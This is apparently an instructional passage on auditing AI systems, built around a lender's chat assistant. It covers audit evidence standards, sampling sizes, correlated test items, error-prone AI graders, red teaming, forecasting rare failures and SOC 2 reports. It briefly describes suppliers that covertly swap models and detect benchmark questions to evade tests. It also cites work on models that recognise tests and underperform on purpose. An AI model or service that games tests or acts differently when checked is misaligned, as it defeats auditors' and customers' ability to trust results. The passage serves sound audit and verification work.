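The auditor can make the transcripts more reliable as evidence by checking them against outside records. Suppose the provider hands over 970,000 transcripts, in which 0.8% of the answers are wrong, but the lender's website recorded 1,000,000 answers. The claim would be false if more than 2,240 of the 30,000 missing answers, or about 7.5%, were wrong. An error rate that high is quite possible if the fault that lost the transcripts also affected the answers.

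### The evidence standard and its revision

ISA 500 sets the international rules on evidence for company audits. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), published by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, reprints the existing text. Auditors must "consider" how relevant and reliable information is. If the company produced the information, they must also evaluate whether it is reliable enough, which can mean getting evidence that it is accurate and complete.

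The IAASB unanimously approved a draft revision in June 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version. The board proposes to wait at least 18 months after that before the new rules take effect, so they would probably first apply to accounts for periods starting around the middle of 2029.

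AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the proposed changes to the international standards. Auditors would have to "evaluate" the relevance and reliability of information, rather than just consider them. They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter in the case: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information would become evidence only once the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so test results emailed by the AI system's provider would not count until then.

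The draft also contains guidance on whether automated controls that use emerging technology work consistently. Auditors have often tested an automated control only a few times because ordinary software does the same thing every time, but a filter built on a language model may not.

ISA 500 does not govern engagements on AI systems, which remain under ISAE 3000 and its older wording. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) also explains that the board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Auditors of AI can still use the five attributes as a list of questions. For the lender's transcripts, they would ask whether customers received these words, whether any conversations are missing and whether someone chose which ones to hand over.

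### The techniques applied to an AI system

Auditors have seven standard techniques: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation, recalculation, analytical procedures and re-performance.

Inspection means examining records or physical things. For AI systems, *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes documents that people update occasionally from traces that the running system leaves. In one of its cases, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details, such as the operator's name, from environmental permits. The useful traces included version numbers, timestamps, the system's confidence in each detail and the corrections that staff made. These traces can show which version ran and when, whereas a design document mainly shows what the company intended.

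The records an auditor needs often do not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that people in the industry tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and lists poor logging among the main obstacles to audits. An auditor cannot recreate a missing log in April, so it is worth asking the provider before January to keep all records.

In observation, the auditor watches people work, for example as the provider's supervisor re-marks transcripts or an engineer releases a new version of the assistant. This shows that staff can follow the procedure and did so while the auditor was watching.

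Inquiry means asking questions. It may reveal an error, but under the IAASA text it ordinarily can't show on its own that there is no material error or that a control worked. An auditor might also ask the assistant which model it runs on or why it quoted a certain fee. The reply will probably be fluent, but it is another output of the system under test and may be false.

In a confirmation, the auditor writes to a third party, who replies directly to the auditor. The supplier of the underlying language model could confirm which version the provider's account used and how many requests it sent. If the assistant gave a million answers but the supplier recorded only 600,000 requests, the provider would have to explain where the other 400,000 answers came from. The supplier's reply would not show whether any of the answers were right.

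Recalculation checks the arithmetic. Suppose the provider found error rates of 0.5% in January, 0.6% in February and 1.6% in March, and reports the simple average, 0.9%. If the assistant gave 200,000 answers in each of the first two months and 600,000 in March, the correct weighted figure is 1.18%, which is above the limit. The auditor can find this mistake in minutes, but the new figure still depends on the provider's marking.

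In analytical procedures, the auditor estimates what a figure should be and compares it with what the company reports. Say the lender changed its late fee in February and the provider took three days to update the assistant's fee table. The assistant gives about 11,000 answers a day. If a tenth of them quote the late fee, about 3,300 answers were wrong over the three days, which should have raised February's error rate by about one percentage point. If the provider reports 0.7% for both January and February, the auditor has good reason to doubt the marking.

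### Re-performance when the answers vary

Re-performance means repeating a procedure and comparing the results. When an auditor redoes a bank reconciliation, the total should match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. The lender's assistant might answer a question differently than it did in January, even if the auditor restores January's fee table and instructions.

The auditor therefore has to decide whether a match means the same words, the same fee and rights, or the same mark under the marking guide. The same mark is enough to test the 1% claim. Identical wording matters mainly if the auditor suspects someone has edited a transcript.

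One way to get identical wording is to fix the seed, the starting number from which the software computes its "random" choices. With the same seed, model, settings, documents and question, the assistant should in principle repeat its answer word for word. A match is strong evidence that this system produced the recorded answer.

A mismatch proves much less than a match, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The provider may also be unable to set the seed if it rents the model from a supplier. Even a match is no evidence of how the model would answer with other seeds, so this method is better for checking records than for estimating an error rate.

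Repeated runs show how often the assistant fails on a particular question. Suppose it gets a question about early repayment wrong 2% of the time, and the auditor re-runs a transcript that contains the error. A single re-run will give the right answer 98% of the time, so an auditor who expected a match might wrongly suspect the transcript. With 100 re-runs, the auditor has an 87% chance of seeing the error at least once, but all those runs provide evidence about only one question.

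The auditor could instead compare the distribution, or overall mix, of the recorded answers with that of the re-run answers, without expecting each pair to match. For example, the auditor could take 1,000 recorded answers about late payment and re-run each question once.

| Answer | Recorded | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fee, mentions the grace period | 800 | 600 |
| Correct fee, leaves out the grace period | 190 | 390 |
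| Wrong fee | 10 | 10 |

A marker who counts only false statements finds an error rate of 1% both times and reports a match, while one who also counts the omission finds 20% and then 40%. The assistant's behaviour has changed, but the criteria determine whether the change matters.

The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference would be a problem. Small samples rarely reveal any difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the two sets of answers are alike. For the lender's claim, comparing distributions topic by topic is probably the most useful of the three methods, because the claim is about a rate.

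### Whether the tested system is the one customers use

The lender's assistant includes a language model, the provider's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), filters that block some answers, and tools such as the one that looks up fees. Changing any of these can change the error rate, even if the product keeps the same name. An auditor might get a test account with no filter, or with a newer model than customers had. If the version tested in April went live on 1 March, the results directly cover only the last month of the quarter.

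The auditor needs evidence for each part.

| Part | Evidence that customers had the same one |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version number logged with each answer, and the supplier's confirmation |
| System prompt | Dated copies, and a digital fingerprint logged with each answer |
| Filters | Logs of blocked answers, and test questions that the filters should block |
| Tools and documents | A record of each lookup, compared with the lender's own fee table |

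A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Most of these logs come from the provider, so the auditor must also test the controls over them. It helps to send some questions through the lender's public website, as a customer would. Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which auditors use software to impersonate users.

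The model is hard to verify from outside because a supplier can secretly replace it to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways of doing this, including using a compressed copy of the model, sending only some requests to a substitute, and evading benchmark tests. Evasion is the worst of these for an auditor. A supplier that recognises the test questions can use the real model for those alone, so asking more of them would not help.

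Even without such tricks, related models can give very similar answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that sellers can make the remaining differences harder to detect by changing the prompt or editing the output. Some other checks avoid this problem but need either access to the model while it runs or an honest report from the seller.

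A newer method needs only the text that the service returns. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a separate copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each reply. After adjusting for legitimate differences in settings, the auditor counts the replies that still look unusual. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 US cents.

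This takes few enough resources to be worth doing, but an auditor could still miss the substitution almost a third of the time in some of those 13 settings. The auditor also needs a copy of the model to run, which rules out most closed commercial models unless the supplier helps. Since the method is designed to identify the model, the auditor needs other evidence about the system prompt, filters and tools.

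### What queries alone can establish

Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access: to the training data, to the training procedure, to the model's structure without its learned values, and to the finished model. They set the ability to query the finished model as the minimum because models that share the same data, procedure or structure can behave quite differently.

The other kinds of access can still help explain a fault. Around 2017, part of Facebook's ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen this weighting might have questioned it earlier.

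Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the provider claims that the assistant's error rate is at most 1%, and the auditor checks 100 answers and finds two wrong. An auditor who presumed the claim was true would not reject it, because an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% would make at least two errors in 100 answers about 26% of the time. But the same result does not show that the rate is at most 1%, so an auditor who presumed the claim was false would not accept it.

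The presumption also affects how much a provider will want to disclose. If auditors presume compliance, the provider benefits from releasing very little, since little evidence will rarely overturn the presumption. If they presume non-compliance, the provider has to supply enough evidence to show compliance. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules on hiring tools call for "statistically significant" results without choosing a presumption. A test can give significant evidence against a presumption but not for it, so an auditor who presumed compliance could collect data on a compliant tool indefinitely without confirming that it complied.

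Reasonable assurance seems closer to a presumption of non-compliance, because the auditor needs positive grounds for the opinion, while limited assurance, which is worded negatively, is closer to a presumption of compliance.

Whether queries are enough depends on the claim. To estimate an error rate, the auditor needs to query the assistant and to know roughly what customers ask. But if the provider claims that the assistant never reveals another customer's data, that claim covers the worst possible answer to any question, and the auditor cannot ask every question. The auditor would learn more by checking which databases the assistant can reach, because an assistant without access to other customers' records cannot look them up.

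An auditor can benefit from more access than queries alone, even without a full copy of the model. For example, if the auditor can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, a single run may reveal a 2% chance of quoting the wrong fee. Without those probabilities, the auditor would need many runs to estimate that chance.

Query results show how an AI system would behave in practice only if the auditor has the same system as customers and the system behaves the same way when tested. Work on model substitution and test recognition in 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on both conditions, so Cen and Alur's claim that query results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong. They do list manipulation as a problem for future research, but the 2025 exercise on deliberate underperformance suggests that more access may not solve it.

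If the provider refuses access to something, the auditor can look for the same evidence elsewhere. Under ISAE 3000, being unable to perform one procedure is not a limitation of scope if other procedures supply enough evidence. For example, the auditor may not need the system prompt if there are complete transcripts for the quarter. But the auditor should ask why the provider refused, because the reason may affect the risk assessment.

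### The company's own tests and hired specialists

Providers usually test their systems far more than an auditor could. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. An auditor may still use a provider's work after checking it. If the work comes from an internal audit team, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate the team's competence and methods, how far its position in the company protects its objectivity, and whether its work is adequate for the engagement.

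The auditor should ask for a list of every test the provider ran, including those it did not report. Suppose the assistant's real error rate is 1.2%, and the provider marks five separate random samples of 1,000 answers. Each sample has about a 35% chance of showing an error rate of 1% or less, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one will. If the provider shows the auditor only that sample, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the real rate is 1% or less, even if every answer was marked correctly.

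The auditor also needs to re-mark some answers without seeing the provider's verdicts, starting with answers that passed, because lenient marking hides errors among them. Suppose the provider marked 2,000 answers and failed 14, a rate of 0.7%. The auditor re-marks 200 of the answers that passed and finds two errors. If the rest of the passes are similar, they contain about 20 errors in total, and the real failure rate is about 1.7%. If the provider used another AI model as the marker, the auditor has to test that model's marking too.

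For the lender's assistant, the auditor might hire a specialist in consumer-credit law and another in machine learning. The auditor must evaluate each specialist's competence and objectivity, understand the specialist's field well enough to agree on the work, and judge whether the results are adequate. A specialist who helped write the provider's marking guide would have an obvious conflict of interest. The auditor also has to ask about business relationships, because a specialist whose other income comes from the provider might have a less obvious conflict.

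The auditor needs to make similar checks on specialists the provider hires. Under IAASA's text, the same organisation can be an independent source when it publishes information for a broad range of users, but the company's own expert when the company commissions its work. A testing laboratory's public ranking of chat assistants would therefore be evidence from an independent source, while a report the provider ordered from the same laboratory would be the work of the provider's expert. The auditor would need to find out what the provider asked the laboratory to test and whether the provider could stop it from publishing a bad result.

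## Audit sampling when outputs vary

An auditor who has reliable transcripts and people who can mark them has to decide how many answers to mark and which ones. Marking all million answers would cost too much, so the auditor marks a sample. ISA 530 is the international standard on sampling in company audits. Its current British text, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all the items, so that every item has a chance of selection and the result gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about the whole.

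### What to sample and how to pick it

The population is every item the conclusion will cover, here the million answers from the quarter. The tolerable error rate is the highest rate the auditor can accept without changing the conclusion, here 1%.

The sampling unit is the single item the auditor picks and marks. If a customer's conversation contains five answers and one is wrong, the error rate is 20% counted by answer and 100% counted by conversation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a case of confusion over units. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is therefore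 unknown, though it mattered most to users because they receive responses.

Auditors also need evidence that the population is complete. If a selected transcript is missing and the auditor cannot test that item another way, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count it as an error.

In random selection, a computer picks answers by random number. Systematic selection takes answers at a fixed interval from a random starting point, which works unless the interval matches a pattern in the answers. The assistant gives about 11,000 answers a day, so an auditor who took every 11,000th would get answers from roughly the same time each day. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530 (Updated October 2022), Audit Sampling* (2022) advises against selecting a block of neighbouring items, because they tend to be similar. For example, the first 300 answers on 3 March would probably all come from the same version of the assistant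 and the same fee table.

An auditor can also use judgement to pick the answers most likely to be wrong, such as those about late fees just after the February change. If 30 of 100 such answers are wrong, the auditor has found an important problem on those days, but can't use 30% as an estimate for the quarter. ISA 530 allows samples that are not random, but an auditor can calculate sampling risk only for a random one. According to the PCAOB, a properly designed non-statistical sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one, so using judgement doesn't justify marking fewer items.

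### How many answers are enough

Suppose the assistant's real error rate is exactly 1%. A random answer then has a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance that n random answers are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants that chance to be no higher than the acceptable sampling risk:

(1 − tolerable rate)ⁿ = sampling risk

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sample that can support the claim if it contains no errors:

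n = ln(sampling risk) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For a 1% limit and a 5% sampling risk, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 answers. The table also uses the two other sampling risks from the audit risk model for the lender's assistant, 12.5% and 2.8% (2.78% before rounding).

| Limit on wrong answers | 12.5% sampling risk | 5% sampling risk | 2.8% sampling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
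| 1 in 100 | 207 | 299 | 357 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,079 | 2,995 | 3,582 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 207,944 | 299,572 | 358,351 |

At 5% sampling risk, dividing three by the limit on the error rate gives roughly the number of items to test, assuming none contain errors. In the PCAOB's example, finding no errors in 60 items supports a limit of 5%, because if the error rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 items without an error would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%.

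The 5% is the chance of a clean sample when the real rate is at the limit. If the real rate were 3%, a sample of 299 would be clean only about once in 9,000 tries.

The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The auditor would need 299 answers whether the assistant gave a million or ten million. The bottom row of the table is an exception, because 299,572 answers would be nearly a third of the quarter's total. An exact calculation for one million answers reduces this to about 259,000, still far more than people could mark.

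Sample size also limits what existing safety tests can show. Kaur looked at eight widely used sets of test questions. Seven have at least 299 items, enough for a clean result to support a failure rate limit of 1 in 100, but the largest has only 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on one popular set of 520 prompts about 59% of the time.

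### Allowing for some errors

A test that allows no errors requires the smallest sample, but a good assistant will often fail it. If the true error rate is 0.2%, well within the claim, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error about 45% of the time.

Auditors therefore estimate the error rate, often from a small first sample or last year's work, before they choose a sample size. At 5% sampling risk, the auditor can allow one error in a sample of 473, two in 628 or three in 773. If its true error rate were 0.2%, the assistant would pass the 773-answer test about 93% of the time.

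The number of answers the auditor must mark rises steeply as the real error rate approaches the limit. If the assistant gets 0.8% of answers wrong, the auditor would have to mark roughly 6,700 to have an even chance of supporting the 1% claim.

Extending a sample after finding an error gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass. Suppose an auditor finds one error in 299 answers, marks another 174, and accepts the claim if those are all right, because a planned sample of 473 allows one error. If the real error rate is 1%, the sampling risk is about 7.6% instead of 5%. A sequential test avoids this by setting the stages in advance. For example, the auditor could mark 350 answers, accept the claim if there are no errors, and mark 164 more if there is exactly one. Accepting the claim only if those 164 are all right keeps the total risk at 5%. This saves work when the assistant is good, but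 the auditor has to stick to the plan.

### Tests that resemble one another

The formula assumes that each answer in the sample is a separate piece of evidence. That is a problem when auditors write their own test conversations, because they often start from a template and change the details. Suppose the auditor writes 30 templates and makes ten conversations from each, 300 in total. If the assistant correctly handles one conversation from the early repayment template, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

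Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if conversations from the same template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. The number of independent conversations that the sample is worth is roughly:

total ÷ (1 + (number per template − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. A clean result on 55 independent conversations rules out only error rates above about 5%, compared with about 1% for 300. Kaur warns that putting 55 into the original formula is only a rough method. One common model, which gives each template its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 3.4%, which is still too high to support a 1% claim.

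The real correlation can be much higher or lower than 0.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on school maths problems and found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

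For coding tasks grouped by the software project they came from, the correlation was typically 0.03 to 0.04. At that level, the auditor's 300 conversations would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones, compared with 39 at a correlation of 0.74. An auditor therefore has to measure the correlation rather than assume a standard figure.

A clustered standard error is the usual way to measure uncertainty when test items come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports clustered standard errors that were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary standard error for Anthropic models on three popular tests.

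This remedy has two drawbacks for an auditor. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups, as *GYROval* (2026) notes from earlier statistical work, and the auditor has only 30 templates. Also, if the sample contains no errors, there is no variation to measure, so the clustered standard error is zero and the auditor would seem certain that the error rate is zero.

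Qiu estimates the correlation from a separate pilot test or from earlier results. On the maths problems, Qiu predicted from a pilot that using ten templates would make the spread 3.49 times as large, and the measured figure was 3.52. Confidence intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. However, a pilot requires extra testing, and its estimate may not hold for a different assistant.

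Picking individual answers at random mostly avoids the problem of correlated answers. Many customers ask nearly the same question, but common questions turn up in a random sample about as often as in the population. Correlation matters again if the auditor saves time by picking 30 customers and marking every answer each one received.

### Graders that make mistakes

Larger samples are affordable if an AI model grades the answers, but the formula assumes that the grader never errs. Suppose the grader misses 30% of wrong answers. If the real error rate is 1%, it will flag only 0.7% of answers, so the auditor has to use 0.7% in the formula, which raises the sample from 299 to 427. If the grader misses half of all wrong answers, the sample rises to 598.

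False alarms cause more trouble. If the grader also fails 1% of right answers, it will report an error rate of about 1.7% when the real one is 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

real error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

The auditor has to estimate the grader's two error rates from answers that people have marked. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 answers are right, and the grader fails ten of them. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected error rate could come out anywhere from below zero to about 1.7%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), part of the correction for film recommendations relied on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.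 *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected AI grader gives a more precise result than having people mark the same number of answers. The AI grader has the greatest advantage when about half the answers are wrong. By their formula, if 1% of the answers are wrong, the grader would have to mark more than 99% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. None of the seven AI graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was good enough to beat human marking, although one was good enough on an easier test.

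For the lender's assistant, it would be better to have people recheck every answer that the AI grader marks wrong. That removes the false alarms, and at these error rates people would check only a handful of answers in a sample of 427. The auditor still needs to know the miss rate. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten wrong answers, so the auditor would have to collect more from elsewhere, such as customer complaints. The method of Lee and colleagues allows this, provided the grader is as good at spotting those errors as the ones in the sample, but errors that customers noticed may well be easier to spot.

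Asking the same grader again adds very little evidence, because a grader that misreads the right to cancel will usually misread it every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test, ten verdicts from the same AI grader on each item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts.

### Users and versions that change

A sample only supports a conclusion about the population it came from. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 6% of questions about early repayment and 0.5% of all other questions. If 5% of customers' questions are about early repayment, its overall error rate is about 0.8%. If interest rates fall and early repayment rises to 15% of questions, the overall rate becomes 1.3% and the original claim about it becomes false, even though the provider has changed nothing.

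New versions cause a similar problem. Suppose a new version answered a third of the quarter's questions, and a random sample of 299 answers from the quarter contained no errors. The auditor can support the 1% claim for the quarter. But only about 100 of the sampled answers came from the new version, and they rule out only an error rate above roughly 3% for that version. The lender probably cares most about the version its customers use now. To support a 1% limit for that version, the auditor would need a random sample of 299 of its answers with no errors.

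The mismatch can be much larger when the auditor uses a published set of test questions. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers type. Even so, the auditor can't use a clean result on test questions to limit the estimated failure rate among real ones without showing how the two are related.

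### Uses with no list to draw from

If a developer claims that its general-purpose model is accurate on any question, the auditor can't draw a random sample, because questions that nobody has thought of yet can't be selected.

Financial auditors face a smaller version of this problem, because they cannot find what a company left out of its records by sampling those records. The PCAOB advises them to sample from another source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. No equivalent source exists for next year's uses of a general-purpose model.

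Past questions are the obvious substitute for a list of future ones. They may work well for late fees, because customers will probably ask about those in much the same way next year. They are a much weaker substitute for misuse, because people who want dangerous instructions change their questions when the old ones stop working. The auditor can still specify a list of questions, sample from it and state in the report that the conclusion covers only that list. The developer would then have to narrow its claim to match.

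### Sampling real logs and dividing them by risk

The lender's auditor can avoid most of these problems by taking a random sample of the quarter's transcripts. The questions are real, every version appears in proportion to its use, and the auditor has a complete list to sample from if the provider has kept its logs. Cen and Alur call an audit retrospective if it examines past behaviour, and prospective if it takes place before release or tests hypothetical situations. Sampling logs works only for retrospective audits. EU law has its own sampling rule for audits of large online platforms.

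Random sampling is inefficient for rare, serious errors, such as telling customers they may skip a payment. The agreed limit for these errors was 1 in 100,000 answers, or ten in the quarter's million. ISA 530 allows the auditor to divide the population into groups, or strata, and test the riskier ones more heavily. Suppose 20,000 of the million answers are about missed payments, and all the severe errors occur among them. The limit of ten errors is then 1 in 2,000 of those answers, and the formula gives a sample of 5,990 instead of 299,572.

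Testing only the conversations found by a keyword search for "missed payment" is enough if unsafe answers don't occur elsewhere, but the test can't show that. Under ISA 530, results from one stratum apply only to that stratum. The assistant might also tell a customer who is complaining about a fee to leave the next payment for now, and the search would not find that conversation. Testing the other 980,000 answers to the same standard would lose the saving from testing a smaller group, so the auditor needs some other reason to believe that those answers are safe, perhaps a filter that blocks any mention of skipping payments.

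### Repeated runs

Because the assistant's answers vary, an auditor may want to ask each test question several times. According to *evalci* (2026), scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Single runs can also mislead on individual questions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each harmful prompt 20 times on a small Llama model and recorded whether the model refused in most runs. A single run matched that majority result 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95%. But the majority result can hide harmful answers, since a model that gave harmful instructions in eight of 20 runs would count as having refused.

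Repeated runs are less useful for estimating an overall rate. Miller shows that if questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers (20 to each of 120 prompts) gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

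The auditor should therefore usually spend the budget on more questions. Repeated runs are justified when a claim concerns a few critical questions, or when even a small chance of failure on one of them matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found safety failures in repeated runs of the same prompts on models that had looked safe after one or a few runs. Repeated runs are unnecessary for a claim about past answers, because each customer received only one answer.

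### Searching for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. Suppose a specialist spends a week trying to get the lender's assistant to say that payments are optional and succeeds in 60 of 2,000 attempts. The 3% success rate applies only to the specialist's questions, which the specialist chose because they might work. Real customers might ask such questions every day or never, so the auditor cannot infer an error rate for the quarter from it.

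Any one of those 60 failures would disprove a claim that the assistant can never give such an answer. All 60 together would not disprove the claim that customers received at most ten severe answers, because no customer received any of them. But the auditor could search the transcripts for similar conversations, and finding 11 severe answers that customers did receive would disprove that claim without a sampling formula.

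A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur shows that its value depends on how often the same search would succeed against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt lowers those odds by only a third. An auditor who knew only the teams' success rates against unsafe systems could not tell which team's result to trust.

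To estimate the first figure, the team must test its methods on a system known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such systems but almost never report results for them. The second figure is harder to estimate because someone has to establish that a system is safe. If a tester asks 100 questions, each based on the last reply, they count as one attempt, not 100.

### Forecasting rare failures

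An auditor who cannot test 299,572 answers might try to predict rare failures from a smaller test, using the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. This method measures the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each question, which can be well above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time.

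They then ranked the questions by that probability and took the ten highest. After a mathematical transformation, the highest probabilities tend to rise along a straight line as the number of questions grows. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

They tested this on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

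That is impressive for such a small test, but an error of a factor of ten is large for an auditor. If the forecast for the lender's assistant were ten severe answers a quarter, the real number could easily be one or 100. When the researchers used 1,000 questions to forecast the chance that at least one harmful answer would appear, the typical error was about a factor of 20. The auditor could use a forecast to decide where to test more, but not as the main support for an opinion that there were at most ten severe answers.

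The method also needs either the model's internal probabilities or many runs of each question. In one experiment, the researchers ran each question at least 100 times. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, the same increase as from a 1,000-question test to the lender's million answers. They also assumed that later questions came from the same mix as earlier ones, so a forecast from this quarter's questions could miss a trick that customers learn next quarter.

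## SOC 2 and other reports on AI vendors' controls

If the provider sells its assistant to 200 lenders and each sends an auditor for a week each year, the provider's staff will face 200 weeks of audits a year. Most of the questions about passwords, backups and software changes will be the same. Service-organisation reports exist to avoid this repetition. One auditor examines the controls that all the customers depend on, and the provider gives each customer the same report.

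In the US, licensed accountants issue these as System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. They date from 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, which describes their growth from a niche product into a "badge of trust". A SOC 2 report may well be the only independent report an AI vendor offers the lender, so it matters what the auditor looked at.

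### The types of report

A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. A payroll company needs one because its mistakes can make the wage costs its customers report wrong. The lender's provider would need one only if the assistant did something like post fee refunds to the lender's ledger. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security and up to four other areas, and normally goes only to customers and others who know enough to understand it. A SOC 3 report covers the same areas for the general public, but leaves out the detailed tests and their results.

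SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports also come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. If the provider began requiring its compliance officer to approve changes to the assistant's instructions only in the last week of March, it could get a clean Type 1 report dated 31 March, even though nobody had approved anything in January or February. A Type 2 auditor testing the whole quarter would probably find the missing approvals.

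The international standard ISAE 3402 is the counterpart of SOC 1 because it applies to controls that affect customers' financial reporting, though people sometimes treat it as the equivalent of SOC 2. For reports on security, auditors outside the US generally use ISAE 3000, as SEEBURGER's auditor did in Germany. The American rules have a similar structure. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes three layers, with one standard for all attestation work in the first, standards for each level of service in the second, and standards for particular subjects in the third. SOC 1 has its own standard in the third layer, while SOC 2 auditors work under the general standards and the AICPA's guidance.

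### Inside a SOC 2 report

The provider's management writes and signs an assertion that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls met the criteria. This makes a SOC 2 examination an attestation engagement, like a company audit.

The system description comes next, where the provider explains what the service does, which software, people and data it involves, and what it has promised customers. The auditor checks that the description is fair, but the audit covers only the system described. If the provider sells a chat assistant and a payment system and describes only the payment system, the lender can't learn anything about the assistant from a clean report.

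The criteria fall into five categories. Every SOC 2 report includes security, and the provider chooses which of the other four to add.

| Category | What the controls should achieve for the lender's assistant |
|---|---|
| Security | Outsiders cannot break in, steal transcripts or alter the assistant's instructions |
| Availability | The assistant is running when the provider promised it would be |
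| Processing integrity | The assistant's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised |
| Confidentiality | The provider protects the lender's business information and deletes it on schedule |
| Privacy | The provider collects, uses and deletes customers' personal data as promised |

The longest part of a Type 2 report is usually the list of controls, with the auditor's test of each one and the result. A failure is called an exception. Suppose the provider changed the assistant's instructions 180 times in the year, and the auditor checks 25 of those changes and finds one without approval. The auditor may still give a favourable opinion, perhaps because an automatic test caught bad changes before release. But even if 30 of the 180 changes had lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would include at most one of them about 5% of the time. The lender should therefore read the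 exceptions as well as the opinion. Management often replies to each exception, but the auditor does not normally test these replies.

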